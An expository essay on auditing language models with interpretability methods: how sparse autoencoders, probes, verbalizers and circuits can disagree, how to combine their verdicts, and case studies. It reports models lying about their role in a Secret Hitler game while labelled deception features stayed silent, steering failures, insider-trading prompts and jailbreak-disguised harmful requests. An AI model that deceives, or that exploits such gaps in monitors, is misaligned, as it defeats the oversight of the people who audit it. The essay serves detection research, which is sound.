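# Safety and audit conclusions when decompositions of a model disagree

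## Decompositions, representation claims and audit claims

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. They split the network's internal activity into parts, try to work out what each part stands for, and use the parts to explain or check the network's behaviour. Different ways of splitting the activity do not always agree with one another or with what the network visibly does. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) had language models play a game in which lying about their own role helped them to win. The models lied, but internal features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" stayed inactive during most of the lies the team examined.

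An auditor of such a model might write "this model represents deception", based on its behaviour, or "we searched for deception and found none", based on the features. Each sentence can mean several things, some much stronger than others, and the auditor's methods support only some of them.

### Activations and ways to split them

As a language model processes text, each of its layers computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers treat each list as a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per entry. Early work tried to interpret single neurons, one entry at a time, but single neurons often respond to several unrelated things (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*). So researchers look for other ways to divide the vector. A decomposition is any way of splitting activations, or the computation that produces them, into parts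 that can be interpreted separately.

Arithmetic does not settle which decomposition to use. Take an invented activation with only two entries, (3, 1). In the usual coordinates it is

3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1),

but it is just as much

2 × (1, 1) + 1 × (1, −1).

Both sums are exact. Each pair of directions is a basis, a set from which every vector in the space can be built in exactly one way. A second activation, (2, 2), has amounts 2 and 2 in the usual coordinates, so both parts are active. In the other basis the amounts are 2 and 0, so the direction (1, −1) is inactive. If a researcher had labelled that direction "deception", she would report the concept in the first activation but not in the second. A colleague using the usual coordinates would see both parts active both times and would have no part to label "deception".

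### Four kinds of method

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to rebuild a model's activations from a few active features. Each feature is a direction in activation space, and the full learned list of features is the dictionary. A dictionary usually has more features than the activation has dimensions, because many researchers suspect that networks store more concepts than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap (the superposition hypothesis). As a result, even a fixed dictionary can allow more than one way to rebuild the same activation. If the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), an SAE could rebuild (2, 2) from the first two features or from the third alone. Training penalises activity, so it favours the third alone, but it does not reward features for making sense to people. A person or a language model names each feature afterwards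 by reading the texts that activate it most strongly and writing down what they have in common. The rebuilt activations are also imperfect. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test in which activations rebuilt from a dictionary of 16 million features replaced GPT-4's own, and the model then predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

A linear probe starts with a concept that the researcher chooses. The researcher collects labelled examples of it and trains a simple classifier to use the model's activations to tell the cases apart. For the two invented vectors, a probe could subtract the second entry from the first, which gives 2 for (3, 1) and 0 for (2, 2). *Probing Classifiers* (2021) points out that a probe's score depends on the classifier and the examples as well as on the model. A probe can also find only a concept that somebody thought to look for.

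An activation verbalizer is a language model trained to describe an activation in words. *Activation Oracles* (2025) presents one that takes activations and a plain-language question as input and answers the question. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic use two copies of the model under study. The first copy receives the activation in place of a word and writes a short description. The second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone, and the first copy's reward is higher when the rebuilt activation is closer to the original. The descriptions tend to get the theme right and the details wrong. For a text about a dynasty, for example, the verbalizer may name a king whom the text never mentions. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without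 Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) object to judging descriptions by how well the activation can be rebuilt, because a description can identify an activation well enough for the second copy to rebuild it, yet omit or misstate what the activation does.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim produces some behaviour. To find one, they choose a task, treat the network as a graph, and alter components to see which ones change the result. In an example Šekrst and Geld describe, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 was asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and the graph showed a "Texas" feature active before the answer, "Austin". When researchers replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The nodes of such a graph can be the network's built-in units or features from a dictionary, so a circuit inherits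 the faults of the decomposition it is built from.

A probe picks out one direction in an activation and ignores the rest, and a verbalizer describes the activation in words without dividing it into parts. Neither decomposes the whole activation, but when a probe detects deception and a dictionary shows nothing, the conflict raises the same question as a disagreement between two decompositions. A method's verdict is its result on whether a concept is present, under a given decomposition if the method uses one. A panel is the declared set of methods and decompositions whose verdicts an auditor combines. The auditor might require that the concept show up in every member of the panel, in at least one member, or in a stated share of members that fail for different reasons.

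### Four meanings of "the model represents deception"

The sentence can make any of these claims:

- Information about deception is recoverable from the activations.
- Some decomposition of the activations has a part for deception.
- The model uses that part when it produces its output.
- The model deceives.

In everyday machine-learning usage, any internal state counts as a "representation", so the word makes a weaker claim than any of those above. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) uses three criteria from the philosophy of cognitive science to define a sense of the word that can support explanations. A pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, if the system uses that information to perform its task, and if the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property. The first two criteria correspond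 to recoverable information and use. The third allows for error, so a model that represents deception could classify an honest statement as a lie and act on that mistake.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) drops one of these requirements, that error be possible, on the ground that misrepresentation alone explains nothing. It also objects that tying representation to a particular task makes the resulting claims less general. An auditor has some reason to side with Harding on this second point, because naming the task limits a claim to what has been shown. If researchers have shown that a model uses a deception signal while it plays a game, they have not yet shown that it uses the same signal when it writes a financial report.

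Harding's criteria concern the whole pattern of activations, and none of them requires a dictionary to contain an item for the property. Claims about such items can be ambiguous because "feature" sometimes refers to a component inside the network and sometimes to the thing in the world that the component stands for. Philosophers call the first the vehicle and the second the content. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) urge the field to adopt this distinction in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. A feature's label is a guess about its content, so "the dictionary has no deception feature" may mean that no item tracks deception, or that one does but has a different label.

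Researchers need a different kind of test to show that a network uses information. Sharkey and colleagues warn that a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output, so a good score doesn't show whether the network relies on the information. To find out, researchers have to intervene on the network, as they did with Texas and California.

Showing that a model uses information about deception does not show that it is deceiving anyone. A model summarising a novel about a swindler uses such information without deceiving anyone. Williams and colleagues give the standard philosophical account, on which to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief, and they note that it is contested whether language models have intentions or beliefs. DeLeeuw and colleagues instead define deception by behaviour, without taking a view on what the model believes.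 Their definition works for a test of behaviour, but it fits less well with the hope of detecting deception from a model's internal states. As Williams and colleagues observe, that hope presupposes that internal states make a difference to whether something is deception. Sharkey and colleagues argue that features that only recognise deception may be hard to distinguish from mechanisms that cause it, but that a tool that flags both will still help to find the mechanisms. This is a fair defence of using crude methods for screening, but not for publishing a finding, because a flag does not show which of the two the tool has found.

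Much of the apparent disagreement between methods arises because they test different claims. In the invented example, subtracting the second entry from the first separates (3, 1) from (2, 2) perfectly, so the information is recoverable even though the usual coordinates have no part for that difference. Similarly, *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment by Chalnev in which a verbalizer's descriptions were enough to pick the right activation out of 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, while linear probes still did better at classifying the same activations. A description can therefore distinguish one activation from many others and still omit the property the auditor cares about.

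### Findings and clearances

The four claims are all claims of presence. In an audit, a finding is a statement that a concept or objective is present in the model. A clearance is a statement either that someone looked for a concept or objective and did not find it, or that it is absent. Anyone with the search records can confirm that it was not found, but this implies that it is absent from the model only if the search would have found it had it been there.

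An audit can miss a concept that is present in the model. The verbalizers of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues each read a single layer, about two thirds of the way through the network, and their reconstructions capture 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations. A concept may therefore sit at another layer or in the portion that the reconstruction misses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also note that SAE features "can have unpredictable coverage gaps", and even a concept that is in the SAE dictionary may have an unhelpful label.

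Researchers can measure how often a method misses hidden goals only when they already know what those goals are, and they know this only when they have deliberately trained a goal into a test model, which is called a planted objective. They have no such knowledge about a model being prepared for release. Šekrst and Geld centre their criticism of verbalizers on this problem, because the usual advice is to confirm each description by independent means, and those means are unavailable in the cases that worry auditors most. They also warn that a regulator who has heard that verbalizers reveal a model's "true thoughts" may treat the absence of an explanation "as exoneration".

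### One right decomposition or several

Even after this sorting, two decompositions sometimes give different verdicts on the same claim. For example, Sharkey and colleagues report that SAEs trained on general pretraining text mostly lacked good features for refusal (a chat model declining a harmful request), while SAEs trained on text in chat format had them.

On one reading, the first kind of dictionary is wrong, or at least deficient. Chat models do refuse, the chat dictionaries show that a usable refusal feature exists, and the others lack it because it was of little use on their training text. A dictionary may also be too small to hold every concept of interest. On the other reading, both kinds are legitimate. Each summarises the model's activations on a particular body of text, and someone studying how the model handles encyclopedia articles loses nothing by working without a refusal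 feature. Sharkey and colleagues allow for a version of this second reading. They note that an SAE may lack a concept while working as intended, because the model may not divide things up the way the researcher does.

Williams and colleagues defend the second reading in general terms. They criticize what they call the assumption of the One True Decomposition, which they find in talk of "ground truth" features and of carving a network "at its joints". Their main example is feature splitting, in which an SAE yields fewer, broader features or more, narrower ones depending on settings that the experimenter chooses. No principle determines which number is correct. Feature splitting is a defect only if a correct number exists, though researchers often treat it as one. Biologists work without a single correct decomposition. A physiologist may treat a neuron's firing as one step in a larger mechanism,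 while a colleague explains the same firing by the opening and closing of ion channels, and neither description is more real than the other. On this view, called explanatory pluralism, researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand.

The opposing view starts from the fact that some of a network's operations depend on a particular choice of coordinates. Many networks apply to each neuron a function that turns negative numbers into zero, so the vector (3, −1) becomes (3, 0). In the basis of (1, 1) and (1, −1), the original vector has coordinates 1 and 2, and zeroing negatives there would change nothing. The network applies the function in the neuron coordinates. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, call a basis that the architecture singles out in this way privileged,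 and they define features as units that cannot be broken down into simpler independent factors. If such units exist, two dictionaries that disagree about them cannot both be right.

Sharkey and colleagues make a related criticism of SAEs. The network's mechanisms lie in its parameters and in functions like the one above, whereas an SAE decomposes activations, which the mechanisms only act on. Two dictionaries might then disagree because neither decomposes the mechanisms. But they concede that nobody has a satisfactory formal definition of a feature. A privileged basis does not supply one, since neurons respond to unrelated things even where the architecture singles them out. Some good arguments support the belief that there is one correct decomposition, but finding it is still a research aim.

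Pluralism accounts well for decompositions that differ in level of detail, as when a broad "deception" feature in a small dictionary splits into separate features for bluffing and flattery in a larger one. But it does not justify a label that makes false predictions, because pluralists themselves test labels by prediction and intervention.

Whether a network has one correct decomposition matters to an auditor mainly for clearances, meaning claims that something, such as a mechanism for deception, is absent from the model. If suppressing a component reliably changes the model's behavior, that result holds either way. But a clearance depends on having checked all the relevant parts. If there is one correct set of parts, an auditor could in principle check them all and report that none is related to deception. If several decompositions are legitimate, no list of parts is complete for every purpose,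 and a clearance holds only for the decompositions it is based on.

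## Three rules for combining verdicts, and their error rates

An auditor who wants a clearance to cover more than one dictionary can run more methods, but some may show the concept while others do not. She then needs a rule for combining the verdicts into one conclusion, and each rule produces a different mix of errors.

Take a panel of n methods that look for the same concept in the same model. Let vᵢ be 1 if method i shows the concept and 0 if it is silent, and let k = v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ, the number of methods that show it. The rules set these conditions for reporting a finding:

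- Conjunctive rule: k = n.
- Disjunctive rule: k ≥ 1.
- Robustness rule: k ≥ q × n, for a share q that the auditor states in advance, provided that the methods fail for different reasons.

Without the proviso, the three rules would differ only in degree. Because of it, five near-copies of one probe cannot satisfy the robustness rule, however closely they agree.

The definitions assume that every method tests the same claim. If a probe recovers information about deception and an intervention shows that the model does not use it, the two results are compatible and should not be counted as opposing votes. The definitions also assume that every method could have detected the concept. The dictionaries that Sharkey and colleagues describe were trained on general text and mostly lack good refusal features, so they would be poorly suited to testing for refusal. A dictionary with no refusal feature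 would block every finding under the conjunctive rule. It would block none under the disjunctive rule, but it would make a clearance look better supported than it was, because its search could not have found the concept.

### The direction of a rule

"We applied a disjunctive rule" is an incomplete description because two auditors could both say it and reach opposite conclusions from the same results. Suppose a probe shows deception but a dictionary and a verbalizer do not. One auditor reports a finding because her rule requires only one method to show the concept, while another grants a clearance because his rule requires only one method not to show it.

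An auditor who reports a concept when any method shows it can grant a clearance only when no method does. If she grants a clearance whenever at least one method fails to show the concept, she can report a finding only when k = n, which is the conjunctive rule. Under a simple majority of an odd number of methods, findings and clearances need the same number of methods, since either at least two of three show the concept or at least two do not. This isn't true of other thresholds. If a finding needs four methods out of five, two that do not show the concept are enough to prevent it, and an auditor who counted that as a clearance would clear a model in which three of the five had shown the concept. From here on, the name of a rule refers to its condition for a finding.

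### Split panels

A panel splits when k is neither 0 nor n. If the auditor allows only two outcomes, the conjunctive rule clears every split panel, the disjunctive rule treats every one as a finding, and a majority vote decides each by count. She can also allow a third outcome by setting two thresholds for k, one for findings and a lower one for clearances, and reporting anything in between as unresolved. In the strictest version, a finding requires k = n and a clearance requires k = 0.

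Doctors have had to make this choice for HIV tests. An information note from the World Health Organization (WHO, 2023) defines a "tiebreaker" strategy, in which a third test settles the diagnosis when the first two disagree. This amounts to a two-of-three vote. According to Fajardo and colleagues (2023), WHO's guidance dropped the tiebreaker as a way to diagnose HIV in 2015, and it later recommended a positive diagnosis only after three consecutive reactive tests. Under the newer strategy, two reactive results followed by a non-reactive one are inconclusive, and the person returns for retesting after 14 days. A finished model does not change over time, so an auditor whose methods disagree needs another method or a different kind of test.

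### Error rates of independent methods

Let sᵢ be the sensitivity of method i and fᵢ its false-alarm rate. The simplest calculation assumes that the methods err independently. Among models that have the concept, one method's miss then gives no hint whether another will miss too, and among models without it the same goes for false alarms. Probabilities of independent events multiply, so the conjunctive rule has

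sensitivity = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ

false-alarm rate = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ.

The disjunctive rule fails to report a concept only if every method is silent, which gives

sensitivity = 1 − (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₙ)

false-alarm rate = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₙ).

The sensitivity of a two-of-three vote is s₁s₂ + s₁s₃ + s₂s₃ − 2s₁s₂s₃. Each of the first three terms includes the case in which all three methods show the concept, so their sum counts that case three times, and the last term removes the two extra counts. The false-alarm rate has the same form, with f in place of s.

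Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou (2025), in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, derive these formulas for medical tests. The medical literature also calls the conjunctive rule "believe the negative", because one negative result overrides the rest, and the disjunctive rule "believe the positive". During the COVID-19 pandemic, a study in Vienna used the conjunctive rule, requiring three positive tests to count someone as infected, while one in Santiago used the disjunctive rule, accepting any one positive test out of four.

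This example assumes three methods, each with a sensitivity of 0.7 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1. These rates don't come from a real audit. If the concept is present, the chance that all three methods miss it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, so the disjunctive rule has a sensitivity of 0.973. If the concept is absent, the chance that none of them reports it is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, so the rule's false-alarm rate is 0.271. The other rows follow from the formulas.

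| Condition for a finding | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any of three | 0.973 | 0.271 |
| Two of three | 0.784 | 0.028 |
| All of three | 0.343 | 0.001 |

The vote does better than a single method in both columns. Each of the other rules improves one column and worsens the other, and the worsening increases as methods are added to the panel. With nine such methods, the disjunctive rule would flag 61% of models that lack the concept, and the conjunctive rule would catch only 4% of those that have it. A five-of-nine vote would catch 90% of models that have the concept and falsely flag about one in a thousand of those that lack it. An auditor who can add methods after seeing the results can therefore push the disjunctive or conjunctive rule towards the answer she prefers, which is a good reason to declare the panel beforehand.

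The disjunctive rule's performance depends mostly on the false-alarm rates of its members. Böttcher and colleagues combine three COVID-19 antigen tests with sensitivities of 68% to 75%, close to those in the example, but with false-alarm rates of 1% or lower. Accepting any positive result gives a sensitivity of 97.5%, with false alarms in only 1.3% of uninfected people. This calculation also assumes independence. The comparison suggests that lowering each interpretability method's false-alarm rate may improve a disjunctive panel more than adding another method.

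The auditor can run all the methods on every model, which doctors call parallel testing, or stop as soon as the outcome is settled, which they call serial testing. The error rates are the same, but serial testing takes fewer runs on average. Under the conjunctive rule, she can stop as soon as one method doesn't show the concept. If 5% of models have the concept, the example panel then needs an average of 1.16 method runs per model instead of three. Under the disjunctive rule, she can stop early only when a method shows the concept, and the average is 2.64. Serial testing therefore needs few runs under the conjunctive rule when the concept is rare, but an auditor who stops at the first negative result doesn't learn whether the remaining methods would have disagreed with it.

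### From a panel's verdicts to a probability

Sensitivity is the chance of a verdict given the concept. A reader of an audit wants the reverse, the chance of the concept given the verdicts, and that also depends on how likely the concept was beforehand. Suppose the prior probability is 5%. The chance that the concept is present and all three methods are silent is 0.05 × 0.027 = 0.00135. The chance that it is absent and all three are silent is 0.95 × 0.729 = 0.69255. After three silences, the probability that the concept is present is therefore

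0.00135 / (0.00135 + 0.69255) ≈ 0.002,

or about 0.2%. The same calculation works for every count.

| Methods that show the concept | Chance if present | Chance if absent | Probability that the concept is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.027 | 0.729 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 0.189 | 0.243 | 3.9% |
| 2 | 0.441 | 0.027 | 46% |
| 3 | 0.343 | 0.001 | 95% |

The methods often disagree even here, where they all test the same claim and none has an unusual flaw. They disagree in 63% of models that have the concept and 27% of those that lack it. So a disagreement between a probe and a dictionary may reflect ordinary error, and does not by itself show that the two decompose the model differently.

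When the methods disagree, the probability that the model has the concept depends heavily on how many of them find it. If one of three does, the probability falls slightly, from 5% to 3.9%, because the two negative verdicts outweigh the positive one. If two do, it rises to 46%. An auditor who uses the conjunctive rule reports "no finding" in both cases, as well as when no method finds the concept and the probability is 0.2%. On average, the models she doesn't flag still have a 3.3% chance of having the concept, so her "no finding" is only weak evidence that the concept is absent. Under the disjunctive rule, "no finding" is informative, but only 16% of positive findings are correct.

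If the prior falls to 1%, three positive verdicts give a posterior of 78% instead of 95%, and two out of three give 14%. The same effect prompted the change in HIV testing. WHO (2019) urged countries to require three reactive tests because a larger share of reactive results are false as fewer of the people who come for testing have HIV. According to its 2023 note, the predictive value of two reactive tests drops considerably once fewer than 5% of those tested are positive. Fewer than 5% of the models an auditor sees may well have hidden objectives, but nobody knows the figure.

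The 0.2% figure assumes independent errors, and medical data show how wrong that assumption can be. In *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests performed in sequence*, Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) analyse data from 1,309 patients who took the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. The first test caught 9 of the 10 cancers. If the second had erred independently, counting a patient as positive when either test was positive would have raised sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.99. But the second test missed the same cancer, so sensitivity stayed at 0.90. Ten cancers is a small sample, but we would expect a repeated test to repeat some of its mistakes. The two tests also shared false alarms, which kept the combined false-alarm rate to 14%, compared with the 19% predicted under independence.

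If the three methods in the example always erred together, three negative verdicts would be no more informative than one, and the probability after them would be 1.7%, about nine times the figure for independent methods. Some limits hold even when nothing is known about how the errors depend on each other. For two tests, *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* gives Pepe's results that the false-alarm rate of "believe the positive" is at most the sum of the two tests' false-alarm rates, and that the sensitivity of "believe the negative" is at least the sum of their sensitivities minus one. Böttcher and colleagues extend such limits to any number of tests. For the example panel, these limits place the sensitivity of the conjunctive rule between 0.1 and 0.7, a range too wide to be much use without data on how the methods err together.

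### Versions of the robustness rule

Writers can mean at least three things by a finding that is "robust across methods". The simplest is that enough of the methods agree, as in a vote. The review by Fanshawe and colleagues describes medical screening in which a person counts as positive after at least k positive results out of n, with k and n chosen to keep both false positives and false negatives below set limits. A vote can also give some methods more weight than others. For the three antigen tests, one of the most efficient rules that Böttcher and colleagues found counts a person as positive if the test with no observed false alarms is positive, or if both of the other tests are. This rule has a sensitivity of 84.6% and a false-alarm rate of 0.003%. An auditor with one well-validated probe and two experimental methods might use a similar rule.

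Another version asks for agreement across analytic choices. The auditor repeats one method with every combination of, say, five dictionary sizes and four cut-offs for calling a feature active, then reports a finding only if it appears in at least 16 of the 20 runs. This helps screen out findings that depend on one lucky setting, but the share of runs that agree is not an estimate of accuracy. All 20 runs use the same method on the same model, so the formulas for independent methods do not apply, and a mistake built into the method can appear in every run. A later section examines a proposal to require such a share in regulatory filings.

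The most demanding version adds a causal test, in which the auditor intervenes on the part the methods identify, as researchers did with Texas and California. Without such a test, the auditor may not notice that the methods agree on the wrong property. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) cites a warning by Levinstein and Herrmann that a probe meant to detect true statements may instead respond to whether a sentence contains a negation. If an auditor trained three probes on examples in which the false statements were mostly the negated ones, all three could learn to detect the word "not".

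The causal test adds a condition that a finding must pass after the vote, so the rates for the two steps multiply. If the test passes in 80% of cases where the concept is present and the methods agree, and in 10% of cases where they agree by mistake, a two-of-three vote followed by the test has a sensitivity of 0.784 × 0.8 = 0.63 and a false-alarm rate of 0.028 × 0.1 = 0.003. With a prior of 5%, 92% of its findings would be correct. The conjunctive rule reaches 95% but catches only 34% of the cases. On these assumed figures, agreement plus an intervention is a much better basis for a finding than unanimity.

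A causal test also changes the claim from "this information can be recovered from the model" to "the model uses this information." It does little to support a clearance, because when no method finds anything, the auditor has no part of the model to intervene on.

### What a mistake costs

These error rates alone don't determine which rule an auditor should choose. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that because no evidence makes a hypothesis certain, a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that how strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. In his example, accepting that a drug contains no lethal amount of a toxic ingredient requires far more evidence than accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Both are clearances in the sense used here, and a verdict of "no hidden objective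 found" for a model that millions of people will use is closer to the drug case.

Philosophers call the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. In an audit the consequences can be put into a short calculation. Let M be the cost of missing a concept that is present, F the cost of a false alarm, and p the probability that the concept is present given the verdicts. Reporting nothing has an expected cost of p × M, and reporting a finding has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. The auditor does better to report a finding when

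M / F > (1 − p) / p.

For the example panel and a prior of 5%, the disjunctive rule has the lowest expected loss if a miss is between about 24 and 500 times as bad as a false alarm. The two-of-three vote is best if a miss is between 1.2 and 24 times as bad, and the conjunctive rule is best if the two mistakes are about equally bad or false alarms are somewhat worse. Above a ratio of about 500, the auditor should raise the alarm even after three negative verdicts, which means that the panel is too weak to support a clearance. These boundaries depend on the prior. At a prior of 50%, the disjunctive rule is already best when a miss is 1.3 times as bad as a false alarm.

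The harm an error does depends on how people will use the conclusion. A false alarm during internal screening takes up a few days of an engineer's time, so the disjunctive rule suits screening. A published statement that a company's model has a deceptive objective is harder to take back, so the vote with a causal test is better suited to it. An auditor may reasonably use different rules for different conclusions in the same report.

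Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, shows that such decisions arise well before anyone combines verdicts. Her main example is a 1978 study by Richard Kociba and colleagues at Dow Chemical, in which rats received dioxin for two years. Regulators relied heavily on its liver slides from female rats, which pathologists evaluated three times with different results. In the last evaluation, which the paper industry requested, seven pathologists could not agree on how to classify the abnormalities, so they decided each case by majority vote. A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless will produce few false positives and more false negatives, and the regulation based on the count will probably be too lax. One who calls them all malignant risks the reverse. Voting does not remove the problem, because most of the voters may lean the same way on borderline slides.

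Auditors also face borderline cases. They must decide how high a probe's score has to be to count as a positive verdict, and whether a feature labelled "bluffing in card games" counts as a deception feature. Each decision changes a method's sensitivity and false-alarm rate before the panel applies its rule.

The same rat study also provides an example of a weak clearance. Rats on the lowest dose did not have a significantly higher cancer rate than untreated rats. The dose might have been safe, but with 50 rats per group the study could not have detected an increase of one percentage point, which a regulator responsible for millions of people has to care about. Douglas reports that countries that assumed a safe threshold allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that did not.

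In her argument, values affect how much evidence auditors should demand, but are not evidence themselves. Fear of a hidden objective is a reason to use a more sensitive panel, but not a reason to believe the objective exists. Weighing the consequences of an error is also unnecessary when they would be confined to research, so an exploratory paper on features may not need such a calculation.

### Should auditors leave the costs to others?

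Some philosophers think scientists should report how strong the evidence is and leave the people who act on it to weigh the consequences. Douglas attributes versions of this position to Richard Jeffrey and Ernan McMullin. An auditor who followed it would publish the verdicts of all three methods, with their error rates, and let a regulator or a company apply its own rule. The proposal has merit because an auditor has no special authority to decide how a society should balance delayed products against missed dangers, and because readers with different priorities could all use the same report.

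Rudner considered the objection and replied that a scientist who reports a probability of p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p, which again requires deciding that the evidence is good enough. This reply is too quick, because reporting 46% when the right figure is 40% is usually a much smaller mistake than clearing a dangerous model, and the reader can still decide what to do. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed but defends his conclusion for people who advise policy makers, partly on the grounds that private and public decisions differ.

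Douglas's reply is more useful for audits. Decision makers cannot weigh risks they never see, and by the time a verdict reaches them, somebody has already settled the borderline cases. People also treat scientists' claims as authoritative and act on them. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) makes a similar point about machine-learning benchmarks. In a challenge to predict people's life outcomes, the models scored poorly. The conclusion that such outcomes are hard to predict is a claim about the world, not a policy recommendation, but it can still influence policy. It would do harm if it wrongly discouraged useful predictions or encouraged bad ones.

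The objection is largely right about the last step, combining the verdicts. Publishing each verdict takes little effort and lets a reader who worries more than the auditor about misses apply a stricter rule for clearances. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) makes a similar recommendation, that evaluators report every result with the claim it supports. But it also acknowledges that nobody has yet worked out how to combine limits from different kinds of evidence, including interpretability findings. For a model awaiting release, the sensitivities and false-alarm rates that a decision maker would need are mostly unknown. The auditor who chose the panel and set its cut-offs knows more than anyone else about which way it is likely to err, and the decision maker needs that information in the report.

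## Lies and harmful requests: labelled features against trained probes

In a few experiments, researchers knew from a model's behaviour, or from labels on the data, what an auditor should have found. They did not apply the three rules, but their published results are enough to work out what an auditor using each rule would have reported.

### A game that rewards lying

DeLeeuw and colleagues adapted Secret Hitler, a party game in which players belong to hidden teams. They gave each model a prewritten transcript in which it played the Fascist Leader, who wins by getting elected president. In the sixth round, the other players ask the model whether it is a Liberal or a Fascist. The rules forbid lying, but nobody enforces them. The model's role is given earlier in the transcript, so the answer "Liberal" is easy to score as a lie.

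All 38 models lied at least once, but this doesn't show that each model lied often. Grok 3 lied in only 2 of its 10 trials, and the number of trials per model ranged from 2 to 30. The instructions also told the models to play "ruthlessly to win", so the lies were not spontaneous.

To see what happened inside a model during these lies, the team used GemmaScope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. A language model had written the feature labels, and the team searched them for words such as "deception" and "manipulation". Four features, labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts", stayed inactive during most of the lies. Only one feature, about secrecy in interactions, was reliably active. An appendix lists two of the four inactive features as "consistently flagged", but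 does not say whether this means that they activated during the lies or that the keyword search found them.

Suppose an auditor uses the five features as a panel to decide whether the model is lying. The conjunctive rule and a majority vote would both wrongly give no finding. The disjunctive rule correctly gives a finding, but perhaps by luck. Every player in this game has a secret role, so a secrecy feature may also be active during honest speeches, and the team doesn't report activations for those. They could have checked by assigning the model to the Liberals and leaving everything else unchanged, so that "I am a Liberal" would be true. The robustness rule cannot give a finding here, because all five features come from one dictionary and one labelling procedure.

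### Steering, and a test on stock trades

The researchers also steered another model, Llama 3.3 70B, by raising or lowering the activity of features in an SAE from the company Goodfire while the model wrote its answer. They tried more than 100 features with labels related to deception, scheming, identity and similar topics. The model still lied about its team when they set a feature such as "tactical deception and misdirection methods" to its minimum or maximum. Steering did work for simpler topics, since they could stop the model from mentioning bananas by adjusting a banana feature.

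Steering did affect lying in three cases. Suppressing three features at once occasionally prevented the lie, but made the model's text much less coherent. Maximising a feature labelled "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty confessions that read like public apologies. Maximising "People falling for deception or trickery" made the model lie on prompts it otherwise answered honestly.

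An auditor who reported a causal role for deception features because of that last result would be applying the disjunctive rule to more than 100 tests. If each test had a 1% false-alarm rate and they erred independently, 100 of them would produce at least one false alarm 63% of the time. Under the conjunctive rule or any ordinary vote, the auditor would report no causal role. Nobody knows whether that is correct, because the experiment shows that the model lied but not how. DeLeeuw and colleagues point out that the model may need the same features to lie and to play the game at all. In that case, some of the interventions that made its answers nonsensical may have changed the features it uses to lie.

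The team got a more encouraging result when they looked at many features together and ignored the labels. They wrote 149 prompts in which a model acting as a stockbroker could trade on inside information, and compared the responses in which it made the trade with those in which it refused. Feature activations differed visibly between the two groups in dictionaries for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 70-billion-parameter model.

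Because both dictionaries agree, an audit would produce a finding under either the conjunctive or the disjunctive rule. That finding is correct if it claims only that activations differ between responses that trade and responses that refuse. DeLeeuw and colleagues also suggest that the pattern reflects ethical decision-making, but they have little evidence for this. The features that differed most had labels such as "Financial trading transactions" and "Trade execution code patterns", and a response that executes a trade will contain more trading language than one that declines. The team calls its results preliminary and did not test the separation on new prompts or on another subject.

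### Harmful requests in unfamiliar disguises

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a better controlled comparison to test whether SAE features would help to detect users with harmful intentions. They took harmful requests from one public dataset and harmless ones from another, and disguised some of the harmful ones with jailbreaks, texts designed to make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. They also made some harmful-looking prompts innocent, for example by asking only how many words the request contained. They trained on 4,046 labelled examples and kept 3,850 for a harder test, which used datasets and jailbreaks that did not appear in training.

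The team compared two kinds of linear classifier on Gemma 2 9B. A dense probe uses the whole activation, while a sparse probe uses only a few SAE features, such as those whose activity differs most between harmful and harmless prompts. They measured each probe by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

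The dense probe scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single feature could not fit even the training examples. A sparse probe with about 20 features fit them and worked on new prompts of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar kinds. The team had expected sparse probes to work better on new disguises, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

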